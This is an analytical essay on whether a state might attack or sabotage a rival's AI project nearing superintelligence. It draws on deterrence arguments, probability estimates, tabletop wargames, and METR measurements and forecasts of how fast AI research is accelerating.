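Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman use similar reasoning to argue against racing to build superintelligence. Their 2025 paper *The Manhattan Trap* calls such a race self-defeating. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites the paper and lists their preferred course, not developing superintelligence at all, among the ways to avoid a preventive war. People who want a Western crash programme usually argue that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Rival governments that believe this and can see the programme under way have a reason to attack it. They have much less reason if they doubt the advantage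 or think they could soon catch up. Racing is therefore most likely to provoke an attack when the case for racing looks strongest.

### Delaney's estimate

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three premises and estimates the probability of each. For simplicity, he assumes the United States is ahead and China is considering sabotage. Each estimate assumes the earlier premises hold, so multiplying the three gives the probability that all of them hold.

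| Premise | Delaney's credence | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% | 70% |
| China attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months | about 60% | 42% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% | 25% |

Success here means that the threat or use of sabotage slows AI development by at least six months, and possibly much longer. It does not require that superintelligence is never built or that the arrangement lasts. Delaney treats it as a separate question whether the two countries could keep such a standoff stable for years without one of them secretly trying to break out.

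Delaney defines losing nearly all power as the Communist Party falling or China ceasing to be a great power. Whether Chinese leaders would expect this depends partly on the speed of AI progress. They might not notice in time if it were too fast, and the United States might never gain a decisive lead if it were too slow. Delaney thinks a transition lasting months or years would probably give China time to notice and respond. He doubts that Chinese leaders would expect such a loss mainly because nuclear weapons are very hard to neutralise. Even an attack by swarms of tiny drones on China's missile launchers would probably miss some, and dozens of warheads might survive.

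The second premise covers attacks of widely varying severity. The mildest are cyberattacks on training runs and unattributed sabotage, such as hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables. Assassinations of researchers and missile strikes are more severe, and the most extreme is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which would destroy electronics across much of the country. Delaney thinks China is far less likely to choose the severe methods than the mild ones. But the mild methods are also the least likely to cause a six-month delay, because a developer can return to a saved copy of its model and repair a cable. The 60% credence looks like the weakest of the three numbers, because it requires either that cyberattacks and covert sabotage work very well or that China is fairly willing to go beyond them.

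Delaney lists several reasons why China might hold back. It could fear American retaliation. It could expect to copy American advances soon after they appear, perhaps by stealing model weights, although it might have too few chips to make full use of them. The United States could also expand its computing power so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack. He also notes that missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects lie far outside accepted behaviour. That norm looks weaker since Iran hit Amazon's data centres and Ukraine hit Yandex's, although both attackers were already at war.

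The third premise is that the United States would accept a slowdown. Delaney argues that most Americans do not much care about achieving dominance through AI and would care a great deal about avoiding nuclear war. China could make a deal easier by limiting its own AI development as well. But American leaders might think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, or they might continue the work in underground data centres.

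Delaney's headline figure leaves out the most dangerous outcome, in which China attacks and causes a serious delay but the United States refuses to back down. His numbers imply about a 17% chance of this outcome, which makes it two-thirds as likely as the success he describes. It is also the outcome most likely to lead to war. The headline figure is sensitive to his credences, falling to 15% if each were ten percentage points lower and rising to 39% if each were ten points higher.

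Delaney's 42% is compatible with Burdette and Demelash's low probability of war, because a successful cyberattack would count toward Delaney's figure but need not lead to war. They still disagree about how likely a state is to attack the leader. Delaney thinks it more likely than not that a China which feared for its survival would do so effectively, while Burdette and Demelash consider this kind of attack less likely than one by a state defending its monopoly.

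### The CNAS report and its headlines

In August 2026 the question reached a wider public through CNAS, whose report *Superpowers and AGI* examines competition between the United States and China. Its author, Jacob Stokes, is a former official of the Obama administration. He does not predict when AGI will arrive. He assumes that it is imminent or already exists, and divides the choices that governments would then face into four phases:

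1. both states are pursuing AGI;
2. one state is on the cusp of it;
3. one state has it and the other does not;
4. both states have it.

An attack to prevent a monopoly would come no later than the second phase, and an attack to preserve one would come in the third. Stokes warns that the phases might be hard to tell apart if AGI does not arrive at a distinct moment or if outsiders cannot observe its arrival. A government could then attack a rival it believed was about to achieve AGI when the rival had already done so.

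Stokes also doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance. Its owner would have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence without giving up too much in the process, and might fail. If he is right, a trailing government would have some time to respond even after its rival's breakthrough, and so would feel less pressure to strike beforehand. He recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, which it could try to do in that time.

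The recommendation that attracted attention was to hold an exercise on how and when Washington might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. The other eight include opening diplomatic channels on AI with China. Stokes thought the prospects for such talks had improved because the two countries' leaders had discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel.

The report discusses military strikes. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on the French technology site Developpez, describes Stokes as urging the government to plan for extreme measures, including bombing and preventive cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, and quotes his warning that this would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. Planning for an option is different from recommending it, and an exercise is partly meant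 to test whether the option makes sense.

The headlines left out much of this. On the American site Futurism, the summary under the headline *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) mentions only a call to begin preparing drills. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) said that an American think tank had proposed attacking Chinese data centres. It relayed criticism that the idea was extremely reckless because it used a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure and pushed technological competition towards open war.

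This criticism is almost the reverse of Hendrycks and Khoja's view that a bid for superintelligence could count as an act of war. It shows how a strike might look to the target country. However, a news site's reaction to an American proposal is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do if an American company were close to a breakthrough.

The evidence on that question is mixed. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley. Delaney thinks influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so an American breakthrough might surprise them. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites a 2025 study of China's reaction to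 AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. The study found that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If they still think this way, a private laboratory's success could alarm Beijing even if the US government was not involved.

### Whether the leader could promise restraint

If fear of a rival's future behaviour creates the pressure to strike, the leading state could try to reduce that fear. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. This is an attempt to solve the commitment problem, and the paper identifies two difficulties that AI makes worse.

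The power shift problem is that a penalty that would restrain the United States today might not restrain it after AI had made it vastly richer and stronger. The type shift problem is the risk that a country's leaders or their aims will change.

Patell and Guest use a simple model to show what type shift does. Suppose the trailing state would lose 100 if the leader used its advantage to crush it, and would lose 30 by fighting a preventive war, which always removes the threat. The leader is restrained today, but there is some chance that it will have turned aggressive by the time it gains its advantage. The trailing state holds back only if that chance is at most 30/100, or 30%. (These numbers are invented, but the rule is the paper's.)

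In practice, the trailing state might also be unsure whether AI could ever give one country such an advantage, and whether the United States was on course to get it. Suppose it puts both chances at 50%. Its average loss from waiting is then at most 25, even if the United States would certainly turn aggressive, so a war in which it would lose 30 is no longer worth fighting. This is why Patell and Guest think that modest reassurance might be enough under realistic conditions. But if covert sabotage worked equally well and the trailing state would lose only 5 by it, it would attack whenever it put the chance of aggression above 20%, so reassurance that prevents a war may not prevent sabotage.

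Spending money to look peaceful would not help much. An aggressive state that expects to dominate the world would gain more from avoiding a preventive war than a restrained one would, so it would willingly spend as much and wait. A penalty for breaking a promise of restraint is better in principle, because it falls only on a state that breaks the promise. To restrain an aggressive government, however, the penalty would have to exceed everything it could gain from dominance. Damage to its reputation would hardly be enough, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might be unable to punish a country that no longer needed them.

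For the near future, Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures that would each be weak alone. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint, instruct its AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, and give Congress more say over the use of force. Giving Congress more say would be a large change, since the Trump administration held that it needed no congressional approval to bomb Iran in 2025. Some measures could also backfire. For example, an adversary might infer from new rules for secret weapons derived from AI that such weapons were on the way.

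Their more speculative ideas include placing a large number of American AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. American developers could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. In effect, the United States would deliberately keep a window of vulnerability open. But a country with a decisive advantage might take the chips back by force, or no longer need them.

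A guarantee built into the AI itself would be stronger, but hard to verify. The adversary would need to know that the systems it could inspect would refuse to help attack it, and that there were no secret systems without the same safeguard. Developers can also remove such safeguards cheaply if they have the model weights.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust such assurances, and Delaney finds it hard to imagine a promise that would still bind the United States after it had gained a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest largely accept this for the hardest case, in which adversaries are sure that the United States will get such an advantage and wants to use it. But they point out that a promise may not need to last forever. It could be enough for the promise to reassure a rival until that rival has caught up or found strengths elsewhere.

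Other analysts would rely less on promises or threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) proposes replacing MAIM's threats of preventive attack with a combination of mutual restraint and assurance, and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) calls for the United States to protect its AI industry and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. A country that expects to survive its rival's breakthrough has less reason to strike first. The trailing state can also adopt this approach alone, without having to believe anything the leader says.

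### How much weight these judgements can bear

Delaney's 60% estimate lacks the kind of track record that would make a meteorologist's 60% trustworthy. Weather forecasters learn from thousands of forecasts that turn out right or wrong, but nobody has been able to check a forecast about strikes on a rival's AI breakthrough. The estimate is still more useful than a vague "possible", since readers can see which premise they disagree with and recalculate.

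The analysts are not independent, because they belong to a small group who read and answer one another. Delaney criticised MAIM, then drew on the original paper, its critics and the reply to them for his estimate. Hendrycks is defending his own proposal. When several analysts agree, they may be repeating the same argument. Their views still range widely. *Demonstrating Restraint* places Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) at the high extreme for the likelihood of preventive conflict, and *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, an article by Burdette and three colleagues, at the low extreme.

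Experts agree much more about what the pressure to strike depends on than about whether an AI breakthrough would create it. Nearly all think the danger rises if leaders expect a fast, large and lasting shift in power, and falls if the trailing state believes it can catch up. Observers can look for signs of these beliefs in speeches, budgets and military planning well before any attack.

Analysts may also affect the beliefs they study. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because it seems wrong to keep leaders ignorant of what powerful AI could do, but leaders convinced that it will be decisive are more likely to attack a rival to stop it.

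## Exercises: what players did when a rival neared AGI

In an exercise, players act as officials in the position that the analysts describe. They hear about a scripted crisis and must agree on a response before the session ends. Several groups have run exercises about advanced AI since 2020, and in some of them the side that was behind attacked the leader.

### A Chinese moonshot and an American claim

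RAND describes each session of its "Day After AGI" series as a simulated meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, staff present possible courses of action, and the players recommend one to the president.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company asked for direct government support because its system had crossed a performance threshold that the company claimed was AGI.

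Before the company makes its claim, the United States seems to be at risk of falling behind, so an attack on the Chinese programme would be an attempt to prevent a monopoly. If the claim is true, the United States already has AGI, and an attack would preserve its own monopoly, which is the case that Burdette and Demelash consider more likely. The players could not be sure which position they were in. They had to judge whether 12 months was realistic for China and whether the company, which wanted something from them, was right about its own system.

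Many of the options players discussed involved no action against China. Players often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation to speed up American developers, and some suggested giving those developers access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed more about how to deal with China. Those who worried mainly about falling behind wanted to counter Chinese progress or accelerate American progress. Those who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were prepared to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Countering a rival's progress could mean restricting its chip imports through export controls rather than attacking it.

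How far players were willing to go depended largely on whether they expected the first state with AGI to gain a lasting advantage. Those who did gave more serious thought to measures that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. They also thought there was less time, and recommended a more aggressive response that would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is roughly what Burdette and Demelash's framework predicts, although the script the players were reacting to had already raised the possibility of a decisive race.

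Bypassing slow procedures is risky because they give people a chance to notice mistakes. In 1963–64, Washington spent eleven months studying an attack on China's nuclear plants before deciding against it. A government facing a rival's 12-month programme would use up most of its window for a strike if it took that long.

The players wanted the government to be able to determine quickly whether a rival's AGI would give it a durable advantage. The earlier timing example gives a rough idea of what such a test would be worth. At month 0, a strike was worth only 4, because the government was 30% confident that the project was dangerous. If it could first find out for certain, it would avoid attacking a harmless project and strike only in the 30% of cases where the project was dangerous. Each strike would gain 80 on average and lose 20, so this plan would be worth 0.3 × (80 − 20), or 18.

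But the same test could cause an attack that would not otherwise have happened. If the government's initial suspicion were 20% rather than 30%, a strike without the test would be worth −4, so the government would leave the project alone. With the test, it would strike a fifth of the time. Better information therefore makes a strike less likely when the government is already inclined to attack, and more likely when it is hesitant.

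No such test exists, and one probably couldn't give a certain answer in time. Whether a lead lasts depends on how quickly others can copy the work and how fast the leader's research speeds up, and the evidence on both would mostly arrive after the breakthrough. An estimate would still help, particularly if the government had worked out beforehand what evidence to look for.

### Attacks near the end of the race

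Two Moonshots ends with a recommendation, so it doesn't show how the other side responds. Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and elsewhere began developing in 2018, lets both sides act. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) summarise 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024 in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*.

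Four teams usually play, two as the American and Chinese governments and two as technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each two-year turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and allocates its AI research. Teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done, and they may keep some of those choices secret. The facilitator then decides what happens by rolling dice and comparing the teams' scores for military, cyber and diplomatic strength. Research advances along a chart of technologies towards "radically transformative AI", the game's most advanced level, which includes AGI.

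In "quite a few" games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from reaching AGI. The attacker was typically a government allied with its own country's companies. In one example, China and Tencent learn that Alphabet is close, either from its published research or by spying, and launch a joint cyber operation. They aim to halt Alphabet's project or, if it succeeds anyway, to be in a position to steal the result.

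Players stole model weights or research secrets in all the games, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, and often surprised their victims near the end. Sabotage alone is useless once the leader has finished its model and stored copies, but theft is then more valuable, so an attack meant to do both is harder to make futile. A trailing government has less reason to bomb a rival's project before the model is finished if it thinks it can steal the model afterward.

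The facilitators also noticed that players seemed to regard cyberattacks as a smaller breach of international norms than military force. Teams seldom used much military force before the last stage, except over Taiwan. In about a third of the more recent games, China invaded the island and seized its chip factories, mainly to control computing power. These invasions set the American companies back considerably, but disrupting the chip supply tended to slow AI progress without stopping it. In a few games, players used nuclear weapons.

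Sometimes a government attacked because it thought the leading companies were neglecting safety. China did this more often when two American firms were racing each other. At other times, rivals attacked even when the leader had done careful safety work, because they feared living permanently under an adversary's values. Late negotiations usually failed under time pressure, and when the teams did agree, someone often broke the agreement in the closing minutes.

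Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to believe that an earlier treaty protecting each state's autonomy would be critical, since it would remove the trailing side's main reason to attack. They recognise that such a treaty would face the commitment problem, for which the players had no better solution than theorists do.

The game is less informative about exactly when a government would strike. Because each turn covers two years, players cannot choose between attacking three months and three weeks before a breakthrough. The long turns may also help explain why several teams often reached the most advanced level together on the last turn, since projects a year apart can finish in the same turn. Players who attack on the last turn also don't face the aftermath, whereas a real cabinet would expect retaliation, an election and perhaps a second crisis.

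### Sabotage that slows both sides

MIRI's critique of MAIM draws on two other tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. In both, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. The projects continued more slowly, which the critique calls a stable dynamic. In what its author describes as a limited sample, espionage, cyberattacks and even kinetic strikes had not yet halted AI development.

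Delaying a rival can still help the attacker, but mutual sabotage delays the attacker too. In the earlier case, the rival was three months from a breakthrough and the attacker ten. If each side's sabotage halves the other's speed, the rival needs six months and the attacker twenty. The attacker gains three months before the rival's breakthrough, but the rival's lead grows from seven months to fourteen. To finish first, the attacker would have to reduce its rival's speed to less than 30% of its own. Mutual sabotage is therefore much more useful for gaining time than for winning the race.

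MIRI concludes that states should draw their red lines much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. The exercises support this only modestly. In a tabletop game, the rules and whoever applies them determine how much a cyberattack delays a project, and nobody running a game has a measured figure to use. The players' decision to sabotage each other is better evidence than the slowdown that followed, because they made it themselves, but they probably chose sabotage partly because they expected the game to reward it.

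### Players and governments

Girven, who works on RAND's exercise series, says its aim is "not prediction but preparedness". By his count, policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders had spent more than 1,400 player hours on 52 runs of nine scenarios. A run lasts two hours, so each had about 13 players on average, and the six runs of Two Moonshots probably involved around 80 people. In a later *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) count 119 participants in ten runs of a scenario about an AI-designed virus, or about 12 per run. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts its total at hundreds of simulations, though most of these were presumably about other crises.

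Six runs are enough to show which arguments recur, but far too few to estimate how often groups would choose a rare option. Even if similar groups recommended a strike 39% of the time, there would be a 5% chance that none of six did. With 43 groups, a strike rate of 7% would give the same 5% chance that none did. The larger sample is much more informative, but only about the kind of people who play.

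The players differed from a real cabinet. Intelligence Rising spread by word of mouth among people interested in AI risk, and five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be particularly concerned about that risk. Of the 35 games that were not entirely online, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China. The players knew a lot about AI, which made their technical choices more realistic, but they were probably more likely than most politicians to believe that a breakthrough would change everything. According to the analysts, that belief creates more pressure to strike than any other.

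The designers' beliefs matter too. The three facilitators helped create Intelligence Rising, decided the results of players' moves and wrote the account of the games. They acknowledge that they may have pushed the games in particular directions. They also filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games and relied heavily on memory for the rest, which may be why they reported "quite a few" attacks instead of a number. The game makes an AGI-level breakthrough attainable and sets conditions for victory, so a player who doubts that AGI is near, as many real officials do, has little opportunity to act on that doubt.

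Players also face no real losses. In the War on the Rocks article *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) warn that wargames give players a strong bias towards action that real life does not. People who have set aside an afternoon to play want to do something, whereas a government can put off a decision for months, as Israel's did before it bombed Osirak. This suggests that exercises exaggerate how often leaders would attack. But players also don't fear for their country's survival, and that fear might make real leaders more willing to strike. The bias towards action is probably the larger effect, but no exercise can measure either.

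Heath (2023) argues in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan* that games simulating combat can reveal military problems, but warns analysts against using them to study deterrence or the control of escalation, because political questions require different information. An exercise on sabotaging an AI project has to cover both military and political questions. A detailed model of which data centres would fail does not help much in predicting whether Beijing would regard the failure as an act of war.

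Having people play the other side helps only if they see events as that side would. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation, on a subject other than AI, between American and Chinese teams. The American team believed it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. In Two Moonshots, the script supplied China's moves, so the exercise could not show how a Chinese team might misread American actions. The exercise that CNAS recommends would have the same weakness if only Americans took part. Without Chinese participants, nobody could tell the players that a measure they considered a limited delay might look to Chinese officials like the start of a war.

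## Measurements and forecasts: how long the window would last, and who could see it

Players in Two Moonshots learned from the script that China aimed to reach AGI within 12 months. A real government would have to work out the date from tests of AI models and forecasts based on those tests. It could not act until the warning was clear enough to persuade a cabinet, so its window would run only from then until the breakthrough.

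### What the tests measure

The most widely cited measurements come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours.

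At that pace, the horizon would reach a working month (about 170 hours) in under ten months and a working year (about 2,000 hours) in a little under two years. But nobody knows what horizon a model would need to do AI research without people. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cut his estimate of the horizon needed to automate coding, measured at 80% reliability, from three years to one. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that change alone moves the forecast date for automated coding almost six months earlier.

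The tests also favour work that a computer can check. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easier in coding and mathematics than in choosing a research direction. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found in April 2026 that progress had sped up on three of its four measures, mainly in programming and mathematics. If an intelligence recursion requires good judgement about what to try next, it may be further off than the time horizons suggest.

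Harder tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. A government could afford that, but it would also need access to the rival's best model, which the rival may not have released.

METR also studied the speed of research directly at Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice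 as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

This second study is more relevant than the time horizons to a government watching for a recursion, because it estimates how much AI already speeds up the development of better AI, but its results are less certain. METR's main calculation, based on an index of scores from many benchmarks, gives an acceleration of 1.9 times. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

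### How much time the forecasts leave

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts five days after METR's assessment appeared. Its main milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, reached roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the forecasters expect this milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also put the chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

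Their own model of AI progress, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median date of February 2027 for the first superhuman researcher. Extending the recent trend in research taste (skill at choosing what to investigate) gives July or September. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extending developers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. A government that took METR's assessment as its warning would therefore have between three and about nineteen months before the first superhuman researcher, and some further time before superintelligence. These estimates are not independent, since several rely on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's own figures.

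Other forecasters expect to wait decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey on when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent record of predicting world events) in 2047. This milestone is much broader than automating AI research, and the panel answered before METR's assessment. Neither difference explains a gap of twenty years, because the AI Futures Project gives a substantial chance of a similarly broad milestone before 2028.

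The recent record favours the shorter forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Eighteen months is a short test of a forecast that runs to 2050, but the results are a reason not to assume that the window will stay open for decades.

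The short forecasts are unstable, however. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed. At that point Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029. Less than three months later, the whole group thought it would probably arrive in 2027. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's assessment implied. Between August and November, a government that relied on this group would have gone from believing it had years to decide to believing it might have months.

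### The American lead over China

How long the trailing state has also depends on how far behind it is. Among released models, the American lead is probably a matter of months. In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55 on one index, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53. But American companies have stronger models they have not released, so the lead that matters to Beijing is partly hidden.

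Suppose the leader is six months ahead and AI then lets it work at twice its rival's pace for a year. It makes two years' worth of progress while its rival makes one, so its lead grows to eighteen months at the rival's pace. Theft would reduce that lead. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman researcher, and maybe the model weights too.

### How fast a recursion would run

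David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique of MAIM, worries that an intelligence recursion could finish before a rival noticed it and responded. He argues that the point when AI systems can do research on their own is the latest at which a state could react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give a recursion months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. They do not say which projections they mean, but those of the AI Futures Project fit the description. In its AI 2027 scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence in one year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the same progression would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

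A recursion could last a year and still leave a rival only weeks to respond. Imagine that superintelligence requires five more years of progress at the old pace, and that the first of those years' worth takes six months because AI has doubled the speed of research. What happens next depends on whether each further year's worth takes more or less time than the one before. (The numbers are invented.)

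| Time for each further year's worth | Whole recursion | Time left after three years' worth | Time for the last year's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% longer than the one before | 45 months | 23 months | 12 months |
| The same | 30 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 30% shorter | 17 months | 3.5 months | 6 weeks |
| Half as long | 12 months | 5 weeks | 11 days |

In the bottom row, a recursion takes months, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue. But if the evidence becomes convincing only after three years' worth of progress, there is little time left to respond, as Abecassis argues. Washington studied China's nuclear plants for eleven months, and only the top two rows would leave time for a deliberation that long.

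Which row is realistic depends on how strongly better AI speeds up further progress. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides this feedback loop into three steps. Better models do more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and that effort produces better models. METR's findings convinced Davidson that the first step is much stronger than he had thought. The second is less certain because researchers need chips to run experiments, so a chip shortage could hold back even a huge number of AI researchers. Research at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed without hitting that limit, which rules out the most pessimistic views, but the limit might still matter later. On the third step, Davidson thinks progress has been slightly easier than expected.

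Davidson therefore distinguishes between two conclusions that people draw from METR's assessment. He is confident that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderately more inclined to expect progress to keep accelerating afterwards. Earlier automation would open the window sooner, but the window would be short only if progress kept accelerating. If research is automated in 2027 and a shortage of chips then slows it, a rival could still have years to respond.

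Abecassis also points out that a recursion may have no obvious beginning. AI already speeds up research, and its contribution grows a little with each model, so a developer could move gradually towards full automation without taking any step that clearly justified an attack. METR's findings likewise show a growing acceleration rather than a sudden switch from human to automated research.

### What a rival can see

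In an AI Frontiers article on MAIM's observability problem, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that neither superpower could reliably follow the other's progress towards superintelligence. Governments can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American models.

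METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines effective compute by how much more computing power a developer would have needed to match a new model using the older methods. If a developer doubles its computing power and also finds methods that need half as much for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold, but a rival counting chips would see only the doubling. In an intelligence recursion, most of the improvement could come from methods, while the data centres looked the same from above.

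Arnold gives three further reasons for doubt. Progress may come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to follow. It is spread over many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States. Spying to monitor a project also looks much like spying to steal from it, so monitoring could increase tensions. He thinks China has the easier task, because American laboratories have weak security and Chinese companies work closely with a government that watches for spies. The United States can at least study the many models that Chinese companies publish.

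Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence, not just under MAIM. Abecassis argues that MAIM's remedy is circular. It relies on the threat of sabotage to make states accept inspections, but a state cannot credibly threaten to punish activity it cannot detect, and it would need the inspections to detect that activity. The state could threaten other targets instead, but that would be a much more aggressive policy.

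METR's work at Anthropic shows how much outsiders can miss even when a company cooperates. Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis would help readers judge which row of the table is realistic.

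Outsiders also cannot see unreleased models. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from a single jump, progress had kept its old pace. The internal models rule this out. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would make almost 23 months of progress in a year, so an outsider who assumed the old pace would underestimate its progress by about 11 months. That error is probably larger than the American lead among released models.

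A foreign intelligence service that stole the redacted evidence would still have trouble interpreting it. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it. The service could not rely on official statements either. In August 2026 Anthropic publicly said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report called it plausible that the speed had more than doubled.

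### Hitting a harmless project, missing a dangerous one

A government with poor information can strike a harmless project or leave a dangerous one alone, and making one error less likely usually makes the other more likely. In Arnold's examples, Washington might see China buying chips for a national cloud computing service and mistake this for a rush to superintelligence, or it might overlook an important new model design.

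Suppose a government has to judge a rival's project on 200 occasions, and the project is dangerous on 10 of them. With a sensitive alarm, the government identifies 8 of the dangerous cases but also raises 19 false alarms. If it demands stronger evidence, it raises only 4 false alarms but identifies only 5 of the dangerous cases.

| | Dangerous cases identified | Dangerous cases missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
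|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive alarm | 8 | 2 | 19 | 30% |
| Strict alarm | 5 | 5 | 4 | 56% |

Switching from the strict alarm to the sensitive one prevents three misses but adds fifteen false alarms. If each alarm leads to a strike, the switch is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous project is more than five times as bad as attacking a harmless one. A government that expects a rival's superintelligence to end its independence may well think it is, and would then accept that seven in ten of its strikes hit harmless projects. But if the rival has nuclear weapons, attacking a harmless project could be almost as disastrous as missing a dangerous one, in which case the strict alarm is the better choice.

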